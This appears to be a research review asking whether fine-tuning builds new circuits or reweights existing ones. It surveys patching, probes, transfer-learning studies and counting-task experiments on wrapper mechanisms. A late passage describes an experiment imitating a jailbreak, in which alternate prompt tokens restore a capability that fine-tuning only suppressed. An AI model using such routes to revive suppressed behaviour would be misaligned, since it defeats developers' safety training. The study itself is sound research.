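# Does fine-tuning build new circuits or reweight existing mechanisms?

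## The question and the tools for answering it

Fine-tuning is the continued training of a neural network on a smaller, narrower dataset than the one it first learned from. A language model first goes through pretraining, a far longer stage in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) over an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. A developer then fine-tunes this base model on, say, conversations or arithmetic problems, which changes its behavior. It is much harder to see what the extra training changed inside the network. It may have strengthened mechanisms that pretraining had already produced, added a small step on top of them, connected them in a new way, or built a new mechanism.

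Suppose a shop fine-tunes a base model on a few thousand courteous replies so that it can answer customers. The base model was trained on both courteous and abusive letters, and it will continue an angry complaint in either manner. After fine-tuning, it is courteous every time. Nobody can tell from the replies alone whether the model has lost the ability to insult a customer or still has it but no longer uses it.

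Developers who use fine-tuning to remove dangerous behaviour need to know whether it builds new circuits or reweights existing mechanisms. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, considered three explanations for why an unwanted ability seems to disappear: the model learned a minimal transformation of it, such as a negation; the model truly deleted it; or the model came to rely more on some other ability. They usually found a minimal transformation in their small, controlled models, and they warn that later fine-tuning on an apparently unrelated task can accidentally undo it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) likewise distinguishes fast suppression of behaviour from slower drift in the underlying representations. One of its experiments changed a single level of rules in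 an artificial grammar and continued training. The model came to depend less on some of the grammar's hidden symbols, which is evidence that it adapted to the new rules but doesn't establish whether it lost the old representations.

The answer also determines how much a study of a base model can tell us about its fine-tuned versions. Working out a mechanism takes a lot of labour, and one base model may have hundreds of these versions. A popular method for updating models relies on such studies staying accurate during fine-tuning. Researchers locate the parts of the network that matter for a task, freeze everything else and train only those parts. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) followed Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B through supervised fine-tuning and found that the important parts moved during training, even for a task that the model already got right more than 85% of the time.

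### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights for a particular input. Fine-tuning changes the weights, usually in small steps. According to Jain and colleagues, the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, is often one to three orders of magnitude below the average rate in pretraining. Small steps from a good starting point make reuse of existing mechanisms plausible but don't guarantee it, since many small changes can add up.

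Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a correction to it, so that the new matrix is W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 correction to it holds 65,536. LoRA limits the form of the change more than its effect, because a small correction in the right place can alter much of the computation that follows.

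The training signal comes in three main forms. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model example answers to imitate. Preference training gives it pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

### Components and circuits

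Nearly all the language models in this literature are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something and adds the result back. The running total is the residual stream. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, then the layer computes

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

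and passes h″ on. Attn is the attention module, made up of several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head moves information from some token positions to others. MLP is a multi-layer perceptron block, which transforms the information at each position separately. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out the consequence: the stream at any depth equals the original embedding of the token plus the outputs of all the components so far. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can take out or exchange the contribution of a single head and leave the rest of the computation to run.

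A circuit is a subgraph of these components and their connections that accounts for the model's behaviour on one task. Its nodes are components, typically attention heads and MLP blocks, and its edges are the connections through which one component's output affects another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a small hypothetical example, a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the score of "Prize". The head and the neuron are nodes, and the neuron has two incoming edges, one from the head and one from the embedding of "Peace". Real circuits are much messier, and researchers disagree about when two of them are the same.

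### Ablation and patching

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or to its average over a dataset, then measures how much worse the model does. A large drop shows that the model needed the component on those inputs. A small drop is weaker evidence that it didn't, because some models have backup heads that contribute little to a task until another head is ablated, then take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so the ablated component looked less than a third as important as it was. Ablation can also put the network in a state that no real input would produce, and the drop in performance may then come from that unusual state rather than from the loss of the component.

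Activation patching is more targeted. The researcher runs the model on one input, saves an activation, and substitutes it for the corresponding activation during a run on another input. To find where a model looks up the city of a landmark, one can save the output of an MLP block on "The Louvre is in" and insert it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that block carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Patching won't find the components that deal with what the two prompts share, such as being in English and making a statement about a place, because those features stay constant.

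The direction of a patch affects which components it identifies. Inserting activations from a corrupted input into a clean run shows what breaks the behaviour, which tests whether those activations are necessary. Inserting clean activations into a corrupted run shows what restores the behaviour, which tests whether they are sufficient. With random words as the corrupted input, the breaking test on the Nobel circuit picks out the head, the neuron and the word embeddings. The restoring test picks out only the neuron, because its clean output already contains everything that came before it. When two components can each produce the behaviour alone, the breaking test misses both and the restoring test finds both. Somebody who tested a base model in one direction and its fine-tuned version in the other could easily report a new circuit where nothing had changed.

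Results also depend on the choice of score. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that different metrics and different ways of corrupting the input could lead to different interpretations. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between the logits (the raw scores before the model turns them into probabilities) of the right and wrong answers. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability of the answer by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. A fine-tuned model starts from different probabilities than its base model, so a component that makes exactly the same contribution in both can look far more important in one of them when scored by probability. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) objects that patching confines the analysis to prompt templates written by a person, and that the findings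 vary with the template.

Path patching applies the same exchange to a single edge. Ordinary patching of head A changes everything downstream of A, while path patching changes only what component B receives from A. It can therefore distinguish whether A acts on the output through B or acts directly while B boosts or dampens the signal. This makes it the tool that can find new connections fine-tuning creates between existing components. It takes a lot of compute because a model has many more edges than components, and it doesn't show by itself what information travels along an edge.

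Cross-model activation patching replaces an activation in one model with the corresponding activation from another, such as its fine-tuned version, on the same input. If patching in a fine-tuned head's output improves the base model's performance, then the base model's later layers can already use that output.

### Linear probes

A probe reads a network's activations without changing the network. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations to predict the label. High accuracy shows that the layer contains the information in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it. For example, the activations of the shop's assistant might still contain a trace of the rude reply even if no later layer uses it.

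Low accuracy doesn't prove that the model lacks the information, which may be in a form that a linear classifier can't extract. A more powerful probe may extract it, but a powerful enough probe can also learn the task on its own. Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on random labels as a control and measuring how much better it does on the real ones. They also describe a causal follow-up, in which the researcher deletes the direction that the probe found and checks whether the behaviour gets worse.

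Fine-tuning can also rotate the direction in which a model represents something, so a probe fitted to the base model may fail on the tuned one even though the information is still present. Methods that break activations down into a long list of features and look for those found only in the tuned model have the same weakness. Barez and colleagues advise treating such features as hypotheses.

### How much of the model a circuit explains

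Faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that a circuit recovers when the researcher ablates everything outside it. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, write it as

faithfulness = F(C) / F(M)

where F(M) is the accuracy of the full model M and F(C) is the accuracy of the circuit C on its own.

In a hypothetical case, a base model answers 60% of the questions in a test correctly, and a circuit found in it gets 57% on its own. The circuit's faithfulness is 57/60, or 0.95. After fine-tuning, the model answers 80% correctly. The researcher keeps the same list of nodes and edges, now with the fine-tuned weights, and the circuit gets 68%. Its faithfulness is 68/80, or 0.85. Faithfulness has fallen even though the circuit's accuracy has risen by 11 points. The old components do their job better, and the remaining 12 points of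 the model's accuracy depend on something outside them.

The ratio overstates how good a circuit is when random guessing scores well. On yes-or-no questions, a useless circuit gets about 50%, which gives it a faithfulness of 0.83 if the full model gets 60%. Subtracting the score of the fully ablated or corrupted model from both numbers corrects this. Barez and colleagues list several measures of this type, though they become unstable when the full model is barely better than the baseline. The result also depends on which components the researcher ablates. Prakash and colleagues replaced the outputs of the attention heads outside their circuit with averages and left every MLP block running, so their figures measure whether the circuit's heads suffice when all the MLP blocks are intact.

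High faithfulness shows that a circuit can perform the task. But the fine-tuned model may have acquired a second mechanism that performs the same task in parallel, in which case the old circuit would still score well. Researchers can check for this by ablating the circuit and testing whether the model fails without it.

### Four possible outcomes

*Amplification* means that the same components do the same job more strongly or more accurately. The shop's base model might already have had a circuit that recognises formal correspondence and keeps the reply in the same register, which the new training then strengthened. If so, the base model's circuit, with nodes and edges held fixed, should recover most of the tuned model's performance, and each node should play its old role under patching. Patching the tuned model's activations into the base model should also improve the base model's performance.

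A *wrapper* is a small, localized transformation that changes the output of a pretrained capability but leaves the capability in place. If f is the capability and g is the wrapper, the tuned model computes g(f(x)). With a wrapper, the assistant would still compute its insult, and a few late neurons would turn it into an apology. A probe should be able to read the old answer in earlier layers, and removing a few neurons or weights should bring the old behaviour back. Rapid recovery of that behaviour under reverse fine-tuning (renewed training on data from the pretraining distribution) is weaker evidence for a wrapper.

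In *recombination*, fine-tuning connects components or representations from pretraining in a way the base model did not use. For example, the base model may be able to detect anger in a message and be able to apologise, without detected anger triggering an apology. Evidence for recombination would be an edge that has a large effect in the tuned model and almost none in the base model, between two nodes that do the same thing in both. The evidence would be stronger if supplying the missing signal by hand in the base model produced the apology.

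*Construction* is the strongest claim, that fine-tuning creates a causally necessary function that cannot be found in the base model. For example, the assistant might learn to compute the right return code for each order under the shop's own scheme. To support this claim, researchers have to show by ablation that the tuned model depends on the new function, then search the base model for it and fail to find it. The second step is harder because a failed search may only mean that the function sits in other components or along another direction, or that no one found the prompt that brings it out.

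These four describe where the new behaviour comes from. What happened to the old behaviour is a separate question. Deletion, which Jain and colleagues listed, is compatible with any of the four except a wrapper. So is bypassing an old capability, which *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) lists among the effects reported so far, along with strengthened circuits and thin wrappers.

Fine-tuning can have several outcomes in one model, and even within a single behaviour. The shop's assistant might have gained its good manners through amplification and its return codes through construction. Prakash and colleagues tested a circuit from a base model in versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, and it still accounted for most of their performance on the task. They then searched those versions again and found larger circuits that roughly contained the old one and had many more heads. That looks like amplification plus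 an addition, but the number of heads doesn't show whether the addition was recombined from older parts or built new.

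## Reused and distorted features in image classifiers

Computer-vision researchers studied what fine-tuning keeps and changes before anyone traced circuits in language models. The main studies date from 2014 to 2022 and use networks that are small by today's standards. They compare accuracy, the similarity of activations and the distance between weights. In these papers, a feature is whatever a layer computes from the image and passes on. Reuse means that features learned on one task help with another, which is a weaker claim than saying the same circuit does the same job in both.

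### Which layers carry over

The standard pretraining set was ImageNet, about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues split the classes at random into halves A and B and trained an eight-layer network on each. They copied the first n layers of the A network into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B from random weights. If the new network performed as well as one trained entirely on B, the copied features were general enough for both tasks.

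The first two layers transferred from task A to task B almost perfectly. Accuracy slipped at layer three and fell further from layer four on, but the change of task caused only part of that fall. A control network kept frozen layers copied from the B network and retrained the rest on B. It also lost accuracy when the split between frozen and retrained layers fell in the middle of the network, most of all at layers four and five. Neurons in neighbouring layers had come to depend on one another, and the upper layers couldn't relearn the match on their own. Specialisation to task A explained most of the loss only at layers six and seven.

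Frozen features also transferred less well between more distant tasks. When one half contained man-made objects and the other natural ones, accuracy dropped 25% by the last copied layer, compared with 8% for the random split. Features from the distant task still outperformed random ones.

When Yosinski and colleagues copied layers from a network trained on A and kept training them on B, the new network beat one trained on B alone by 1.6% on average, and by 2.1% when they copied at least five layers. A copy of the B network trained on B for just as long showed no such gain. Something learned from A therefore survived 450,000 further training steps, though we can't tell from accuracy alone what it was.

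Medical images are a harder test of reuse because they look very different from the photographs in ImageNet. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease in about 250,000 retinal photographs, starting from either ImageNet weights or random ones. They measured performance by AUC, where guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking of patients scores 100%. ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, reached 96.7% from ImageNet weights and 96.4% from random weights. A network about a twentieth of its size reached 95.8% either way. With only 5,000 images, pretraining raised ResNet-50 from 92.2% to 94.6% but raised a network a third of its size by just 0.3 points. Much of the benefit therefore went to a model that was too large for the data.

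They also compared each layer's activations before and after training. Pretrained networks stayed closer to their starting point than randomly initialized ones only in the lowest two stages, and the upper layers changed a great deal in both. But the bottom layers of ResNet-50 also changed little when they started from random weights. Similar activations before and after fine-tuning therefore don't prove that the pretrained features were useful. The network may have had so many weights that it could learn the task without changing those layers much.

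Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, partly restored the older view. Across several medical benchmarks, they found that transfer helped in most cases and that feature reuse was important to its success. They varied the amount of data, the type of model and the distance between the tasks. Transfer can give almost no gain on 250,000 retinal images and still help in other settings.

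### Gains without reused features

Pretrained weights can help training through their scale alone, without their features. Raghu and colleagues replaced the pretrained weights in each layer with random ones that had the same mean and variance, which destroyed every feature but kept the scale of the weights. ResNet-50 still learned much faster than from an ordinary random start. With 10,000 retinal images it reached 94.4%, against 94.8% with the real pretrained weights and 93.3% with ordinary random ones, so scale alone recovered most of the gain. In another test, they filled the first layer with edge detectors computed from a formula, and these worked as well as the first layer learned from ImageNet.

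Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, instead removed the features from the images. They cut each image of the new task into square blocks, in sizes down to a single pixel, and shuffled the blocks. This destroys shapes and objects but keeps the overall distribution of pixel values. They then compared a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the shuffled images with one trained on them from scratch.

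On photographs and clip art, the advantage in accuracy shrank as the blocks got smaller, as expected if it came from reused visual features. It did not shrink on quick hand drawings. On all of these tasks, the pretrained network still learned faster than the randomly initialised one, even when no recognisable shapes were left. Neyshabur and colleagues attribute this remaining benefit to low-level statistics of the data. Their experiments can't distinguish that explanation from an effect of the scale of the weights, which the retinal experiments had already shown to matter.

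### Fine-tuned models stay in one basin

Neyshabur and colleagues also asked where in the space of possible weights fine-tuning ends up. They took two trained networks with weights Θ₁ and Θ₂ and tested the networks in between,

Θ(λ) = (1 − λ)Θ₁ + λΘ₂, for λ from 0 to 1.

Averaging the weights of two good networks usually gives a bad one, because the two may do the same job with different parts. The drop in accuracy along the line between their weights is called a barrier. Two networks trained from scratch had a clear barrier between them, even when they started from identical random weights, but two fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights had none, and some of their averages slightly outperformed both. The fine-tuned pair lay in one basin, a region of weights where loss is low throughout. On clip art, their weights were 178 apart, compared with 822 for the pair trained from scratch. Even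 networks fine-tuned on different kinds of image, such as photographs and clip art, seemed to share a basin.

Fine-tuning changed the features even though the network stayed in the basin. On chest X-rays, the similarity between the fine-tuned network and its pretrained parent (on a scale where 1 is identical) fell from 0.62 in the first layer to 0.05 in the last block. At every depth that Neyshabur and colleagues measured, two separately fine-tuned networks resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, so fine-tuning had changed the features in much the same way both times. This is consistent with the pretrained starting point steering the changes, but a path without a loss barrier doesn't show which parts of the network do what.

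### Why a random head distorts good features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains how fine-tuning can damage features that were already good. An image classifier ends in a head, a linear layer that turns the features into scores for the classes. A new task has new classes, so the developer replaces the head with one that has random weights. Linear probing then trains only the new head, like the probes described earlier, while full fine-tuning also trains the layers that produce the features.

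The simplest model of this has two layers and no nonlinearity:

f(x) = vᵀBx

Here x is a list of d inputs, B is the pretrained k × d matrix that turns them into k features, and v is the head, a list of k weights. For one training example with correct answer y, let e = vᵀBx − y be the error. With squared error as the loss, the gradients are

for the head v: 2e · Bx

for the features B: 2e · vxᵀ

Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of each. At the start e is large, because a random head gives meaningless answers. The features may be perfect and the fault entirely in the head, but the gradient for B contains the same e, so B moves as well. (If the head starts at exactly zero, B stays put for one step and then moves.)

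Every row of vxᵀ is a multiple of the training input x, so the update changes only how B responds to inputs that aren't perpendicular to x. If an input u is perpendicular to all the training inputs, Bu keeps its pretrained value throughout fine-tuning. But the head adapts to the features that have changed, so its weights become wrong for the features that haven't.

A two-dimensional example with made-up numbers shows the result. The model has one feature, 3x₁ + 3x₂, and the correct answer is 20x₁ + 20x₂, so a head weight of 20/3 gives the correct answer for every input. The only training example is (1, 0), with answer 20.

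Linear probing trains only the head weight v. It solves 3v = 20, so v = 20/3, and the model is correct on every input. Full fine-tuning starts v at 0 and trains both layers. The feature's second weight stays at 3 because the training input's second coordinate is 0. Its first weight, b, grows together with v. The gradients for b and v are 2e·v and 2e·b, where e is the prediction error, so with very small steps b² − v² keeps its starting value of 9. Training stops when bv = 20, which gives b = 5 and v = 4. The model then computes 20x₁ + 12x₂. It fits the training example exactly but outputs 12 instead of 20 for the input (0, 1).

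Stopping earlier wouldn't have helped. The head rises from 0 to 4 during training, so the answer for (0, 1) climbs from 0 to 12 and never gets closer to 20. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that when the pretrained features are perfect and the test data include directions outside the training data, the error of fine-tuning from a random head stays above zero throughout training, while linear probing reaches zero. Their lower bound on the fine-tuning error rises with the misalignment of the initial head and falls as the error in the pretrained features grows, so it may guarantee nothing if those features are poor.

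The remedy, called LP-FT, is to train the head first and then the whole network. In the example, the head starts the second stage at 20/3 and e is zero, so nothing changes. The base network already had the right feature, and full fine-tuning alone changed it anyway. A changed representation is therefore poor evidence that the old one was inadequate.

### The accuracy of the three methods

Kumar and colleagues tested the idea on ten distribution shifts, in which the test images differ in kind from the training images. In one, the networks trained on sketches and then classified photographs, clip art and paintings. In another, they trained on satellite images of North America and then classified images of Africa and Europe. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new images of the same kind as the training images, and out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on the shifted images.

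| Method | Average in-distribution accuracy | Average out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning did better than linear probing on familiar images because it could adapt features that weren't quite right, which training the head alone can't do. It did worse on eight of the ten shifted sets. The sketches contribute a lot to the average gap, since full fine-tuning scored 55.5% on them and linear probing scored 79.7%. Without the sketches, the gap narrows from about 7 points to 5.

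The cases where fine-tuning beat probing fit the theory. It won on the two test sets that closely copied the training data, and it also won out-of-distribution, by 71% to 66%, on an animal-classification task when the researchers used a worse pretrained network. Using the shifted data to choose when to stop fine-tuning, which a developer normally couldn't do, narrowed the average gap, but fine-tuning still trailed probing, 61.3% to 67.1%.

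The direct evidence for distortion is weaker than the accuracy results. On the animal task, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. This difference matches the prediction but is small, and it was reversed on the satellite images. Real images of different kinds share most of their directions, so the linear model's clean split between them is only a tendency. The effect of the head is much clearer. LP-FT, which trains the head first, moved the animal features by only 0.0011 for familiar images and 0.0009 for shifted ones.

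Later studies agree that full fine-tuning distorts pretrained features but disagree about whether LP-FT prevents it. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) tested LP-FT in a setting where many clients each adapt a shared model to their own data. Full fine-tuning distorted the features severely and lost accuracy on the other clients' data, while LP-FT kept both stable, even when the two methods fitted the local data equally well. By contrast, *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) found that LP-FT only delays distortion. That study measured distortion by refitting the output weights after fine-tuning and testing the network on its pretraining task. LP-FT did well in the early epochs, then overfitted and ended with about as much distortion as full fine-tuning. Two-timescale training, which uses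 different learning rates within one network, caused almost none.

The two results on LP-FT can be reconciled. Kumar and colleagues stopped each run at its best validation accuracy, and their proof that LP-FT preserves the features applies only when the features are perfect. If the features are imperfect, some error remains even with the best possible head, and with enough further training, the features keep changing in response to that error.

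### Language models without a new head

Fine-tuning a language model usually adds no random head. The output layer, which turns the final vector into a score for each token, comes from pretraining and already works, so the large initial error that causes the distortion is mostly absent, at least when the task reads like ordinary text. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 language tasks and found that phrasing a task as filling in a missing word often produced kernel-like training. In this kind of training, the output changes almost linearly with the weights, and training only finds new coefficients for a fixed set of features, which are the gradients of the base model's output. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) builds on this picture and uses a kernel that stays constant during fine-tuning.

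That is not necessarily pure reweighting, because there is one such gradient for every weight in the model. A small change that makes an attention head read a signal it used to ignore also fits the description, and in circuit analysis that is a new edge. So a constant kernel would rule out large changes to the model's gradients, but not recombination.

The other half of the argument doesn't depend on the head. In any layer that multiplies an activation a by a weight matrix, the gradient from one example is an error signal times aᵀ, so a plain gradient step doesn't change the layer's response to activations perpendicular to a. This protection is imperfect in a transformer because different texts produce overlapping activations, earlier layers also change, and common optimisers rescale each weight's step. It is still a reason to expect narrow fine-tuning data to change a model unevenly, and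 to test the tuned model on inputs unlike that data.

Developers do attach a new head when they turn a language model into a classifier, or into a reward model that grades answers for reinforcement learning. The distortion argument and the remedy of training the head first then apply as they do for image classifiers.

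## Counting tasks and the wrapper hypothesis

Nobody has a full list of what a large language model learned in pretraining, so it is hard to prove that fine-tuning preserved or destroyed a particular ability. Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by using small models whose abilities they chose. Each base model could count how often one letter occurs in a string. They fine-tuned it to count a different letter, then examined what had happened to the original ability. They hypothesized that fine-tuning usually leaves the old ability in place and adds a wrapper to it.

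### Capabilities, relevance and wrappers

Jain and colleagues divide every input into a part that names the task and a part that holds the data. In "count a: c a b a", the data is the string "c a b a". They define a capability as a function from data to answers, in this case from strings to the number of a's. A model possesses the capability if, for every input that names the task, a linear readout of some layer gives the function's value. A model can therefore possess a capability and still answer wrongly. Possession is also defined only over a stated range of inputs, just as an 8-bit adder can add only 8-bit numbers.

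Relevance describes how well an old capability serves a new task. Suppose an old capability C computes f(x), and fine-tuning can add a transformation g so that g(f(x)) is right on every fine-tuning example. C is strongly relevant if g(f(x)) is also right on all other inputs of the new task, and weakly relevant if it isn't. Jain and colleagues give the example of continuing a film review in the same spirit. Recognising sentiment is strongly relevant to this task, while spotting negative words is weakly relevant because it often works but misreads "definitely not bad".

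They call g a wrapper when they can identify specific components that carry it out, often in the second half of the model. The definition of relevance doesn't limit the size of g. Because g could perform most of the computation, the wrapper hypothesis depends on experiments showing that g is small.

### A shortcut that solves the training data

In the counter task, the base model counts a's and fine-tuning teaches it to count b's. Jain and colleagues planted a correlation in some of the fine-tuning strings by making the number of b's exactly one higher than the number of a's.

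The string c a b a c b b has two a's and three b's, so a model that counts the a's and adds 1 gets the right answer. Here f is the count of a's and g(n) = n + 1. Changing the last letter to c leaves two b's, but the model still answers 3. If every training string has one more b than a's, training never penalises this mistake. The error can be larger. One of Jain and colleagues' example strings has 6 a's and 10 b's, and the shortcut would give 7. No function of the number of a's gives the number of b's in general, so counting a's is only weakly relevant to counting b's.

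Jain and colleagues fine-tuned models on data in which 0%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the strings had the correlation, then tested each model on strings with and without it. A model that does well only on the correlated strings has learned the shortcut, while a model that counts b's does well on both.

### Compiled models and trained models

Jain and colleagues built the base models in two ways. One used Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), a compiler that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer without training. Operations on single tokens become MLP blocks, and operations that combine information across positions become attention heads. In one example from the *Tracr* paper, an MLP block marks every x with 1 and every other letter with 0, and an attention head then averages the marks up to each position, which gives the share of x's so far. Jain and colleagues compiled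 a program that counts a's into a transformer with three blocks. Because they wrote the program, they knew that the model had no way to count b's.

The other base models learned to count from examples. Jain and colleagues trained a six-block transformer with about 3 million parameters on strings of a's, b's and c's generated by a probabilistic context-free grammar. Such a grammar starts from one symbol and repeatedly replaces symbols using randomly chosen rules until only letters remain. Each string came with tokens naming a task, such as counting the a's in the last 40 positions, and with the answer. The five families of tasks all involved counting or locating letters. Because the prompt names the letter, the later fine-tuning data did not conflict with the old ability to count a's.

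They controlled relevance through the sampling prior, the probability that a pretraining question concerned each letter. The three main settings were:

| Prior for counting b's | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| High | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

After 200,000 pretraining steps, the base model with the low prior counted b's correctly 27.1% of the time. The other two base models reached 99.9%, so they already had the strongly relevant capability that fine-tuning was supposed to teach.

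Jain and colleagues fine-tuned for 10,000 steps at a medium or a small learning rate, which they describe as a tenth and a hundredth of the average pretraining rate. They list these rates as 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, and the appendix adds a large rate of 10⁻⁴. The medium and small rates are therefore a hundredth and a thousandth of the listed pretraining rate of 10⁻³, ten times smaller than described.

### When the models took the shortcut

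The models with the low prior give the clearest picture. This is how accurately they counted b's after fine-tuning, on test strings without the correlation:

| Share of training strings with the correlation | Large rate (10⁻⁴) | Medium rate (10⁻⁵) | Small rate (10⁻⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99.8% | 51.8% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 98.1% | 23.7% |
| 0.8 | 99.8% | 85.7% | 8.9% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |

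When every training string had the correlation, all three models scored at least 99.9% on correlated test strings and near zero on the others. Fine-tuning at the small rate still produced the shortcut when a fifth of the training strings contradicted it, with scores of 99.7% on correlated strings and 8.9% on the rest.

In the top row, however, where there was no correlation to exploit, accuracy on b's rose from 27.1% to 99.8% at the medium rate. These models learned to count b's, or at least to do so reliably, which no fixed adjustment to the count of a's could have achieved. Results were similar on a second task, locating the sixth occurrence of a letter. Accuracy rose from 9.3% to 85.4% without the correlation and fell to 3.7% when every training string had it.

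The models with higher priors mostly kept counting b's correctly. At the medium rate, they stayed above 99% accuracy on uncorrelated strings even when 80% of the training strings had the correlation. But when every training string had it, accuracy on uncorrelated strings fell to 3.6% with the medium prior and 19.6% with the high prior. These base models could already count b's, and counting them would have fitted every training string, so having a strongly relevant capability doesn't guarantee that a model will keep using it.

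Fine-tuning on b's also made models worse at counting a's, most of all when the base model had rarely been trained to count b's. At the medium rate without the correlation, final accuracy on a's was 10.2% with the low prior, 85.3% with the medium prior and 97.5% with the high prior. Accuracy alone could not show whether the low-prior models had lost the ability, so Jain and colleagues examined the models' internals.

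### Pruning the wrapper

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero. Jain and colleagues chose which weights to prune by estimating how removing each one would change the loss on the old task. Setting a weight w to zero changes the loss by roughly −w times its gradient, so removing the weights with the largest product of value and gradient should reduce that loss most. They pruned whole neurons (rows of a weight matrix) in the grammar models and individual weights in the compiled ones.

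In low-prior models fine-tuned at the small learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons improved the count of a's but worsened the count of b's. In the compiled model, removing a single weight raised accuracy on a's by over 60 percentage points if the fine-tuning strings had the correlation. The pruned model still gave a range of answers, so it had not just settled on a common number.

How often a wrapper appeared depended on the learning rate. In low-prior grammar models, Jain and colleagues report that fine-tuning at the small rate produced a wrapper at every correlation level. At the medium rate they found one only when the training data contained the correlation, and at the large rate only when every string had it. In some high-prior models, fine-tuning at the large rate instead produced what they call an inhibitor, which blocks the count of a's without using it for anything. In those cases,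 pruning recovered only part of the original performance.

Improvement after pruning doesn't prove that a model had a wrapper. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) searched three ordinary language models of about 3 billion parameters for attention heads whose removal would improve performance on a given task. Removing up to three heads raised accuracy on unseen questions in all twelve combinations of model and task, by 1.3 to 13.1 percentage points. The largest gain was on arithmetic, where one model's accuracy rose from 70.4% to 83.5%.

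They also analysed a small attention model trained on two tasks that require it to treat the same input feature differently. Training concentrated the feature in particular heads, and removing one of these heads helped one task and hurt the other. Conflict between tasks can therefore produce the same trade-off as a wrapper, even without a separate fine-tuning stage.

The counting experiments have two advantages over such a search. Jain and colleagues knew that the base model could count a's, and a single weight is far too small to contain a counter. If removing one weight brings the count back, the rest of the network must still be able to compute it. The result for pruning 5 to 15 neurons is weaker evidence, because the researchers chose those neurons using correct answers to the old task. A useful control would be to apply the same pruning to a model that had never learned to count a's.

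### Reading the old count with probes

Jain and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the output of each of the six blocks to predict the number of a's. In most settings, accuracy changed from block to block much as it did in the base model, so the probe could still recover the count. Accuracy dropped after fine-tuning at the medium learning rate when the prior was low, and it dropped further at the large rate, again mainly in the low-prior models.

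Part of this persistence follows from the design, because a model that adds 1 to the number of a's has to compute that number first. As expected, the probes read the a's more accurately when more of the fine-tuning strings had the correlation. Models trained without the correlation are a better test, since the number of a's doesn't help them. At the small rate, probes could still read the number of a's in these models, but the low-prior models had reached only 51.8% on the new task, so fine-tuning had changed rather little. The high-prior models are better evidence of preservation, because they counted b's almost perfectly and could still count a's.

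Another experiment imitated a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something its training was meant to prevent. Jain and colleagues pretrained the base model with three different tokens that all meant "count". One appeared with every letter, and the other two appeared only with the letter a. They then fine-tuned the model to count b's using the token that had appeared with every letter.

After fine-tuning, the model could no longer count a's when the prompt used the shared token. It still counted them perfectly with either of the other two tokens, as long as the prior for b had been high enough in pretraining, so fine-tuning had not removed the ability. Probes could also recover the number of a's from the middle layers when the prompt used the shared token.

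### When attention moves to the new letter

An attention head gives each position a set of weights over the positions it reads from. In the compiled model, these attention weights are easy to interpret because the program that counts a's attends only to a's. Jain and colleagues compared the attention weights before and after fine-tuning the model to count b's.

After fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻³, the head still attended to a's, and without the correlation the model counted only 27.2% of test strings correctly. At 10⁻², again without the correlation, the head began to attend to b's, and accuracy on uncorrelated strings reached 98.8%. The head also still attended to a's, which Jain and colleagues take as a sign that the old capability survived. When every training string had the correlation, attention stayed on the a's, and the model scored 98.3% on test strings with the correlation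 and 0.2% on those without it. These learning rates aren't directly comparable with those of the grammar models, because the compiled models needed a different optimiser.

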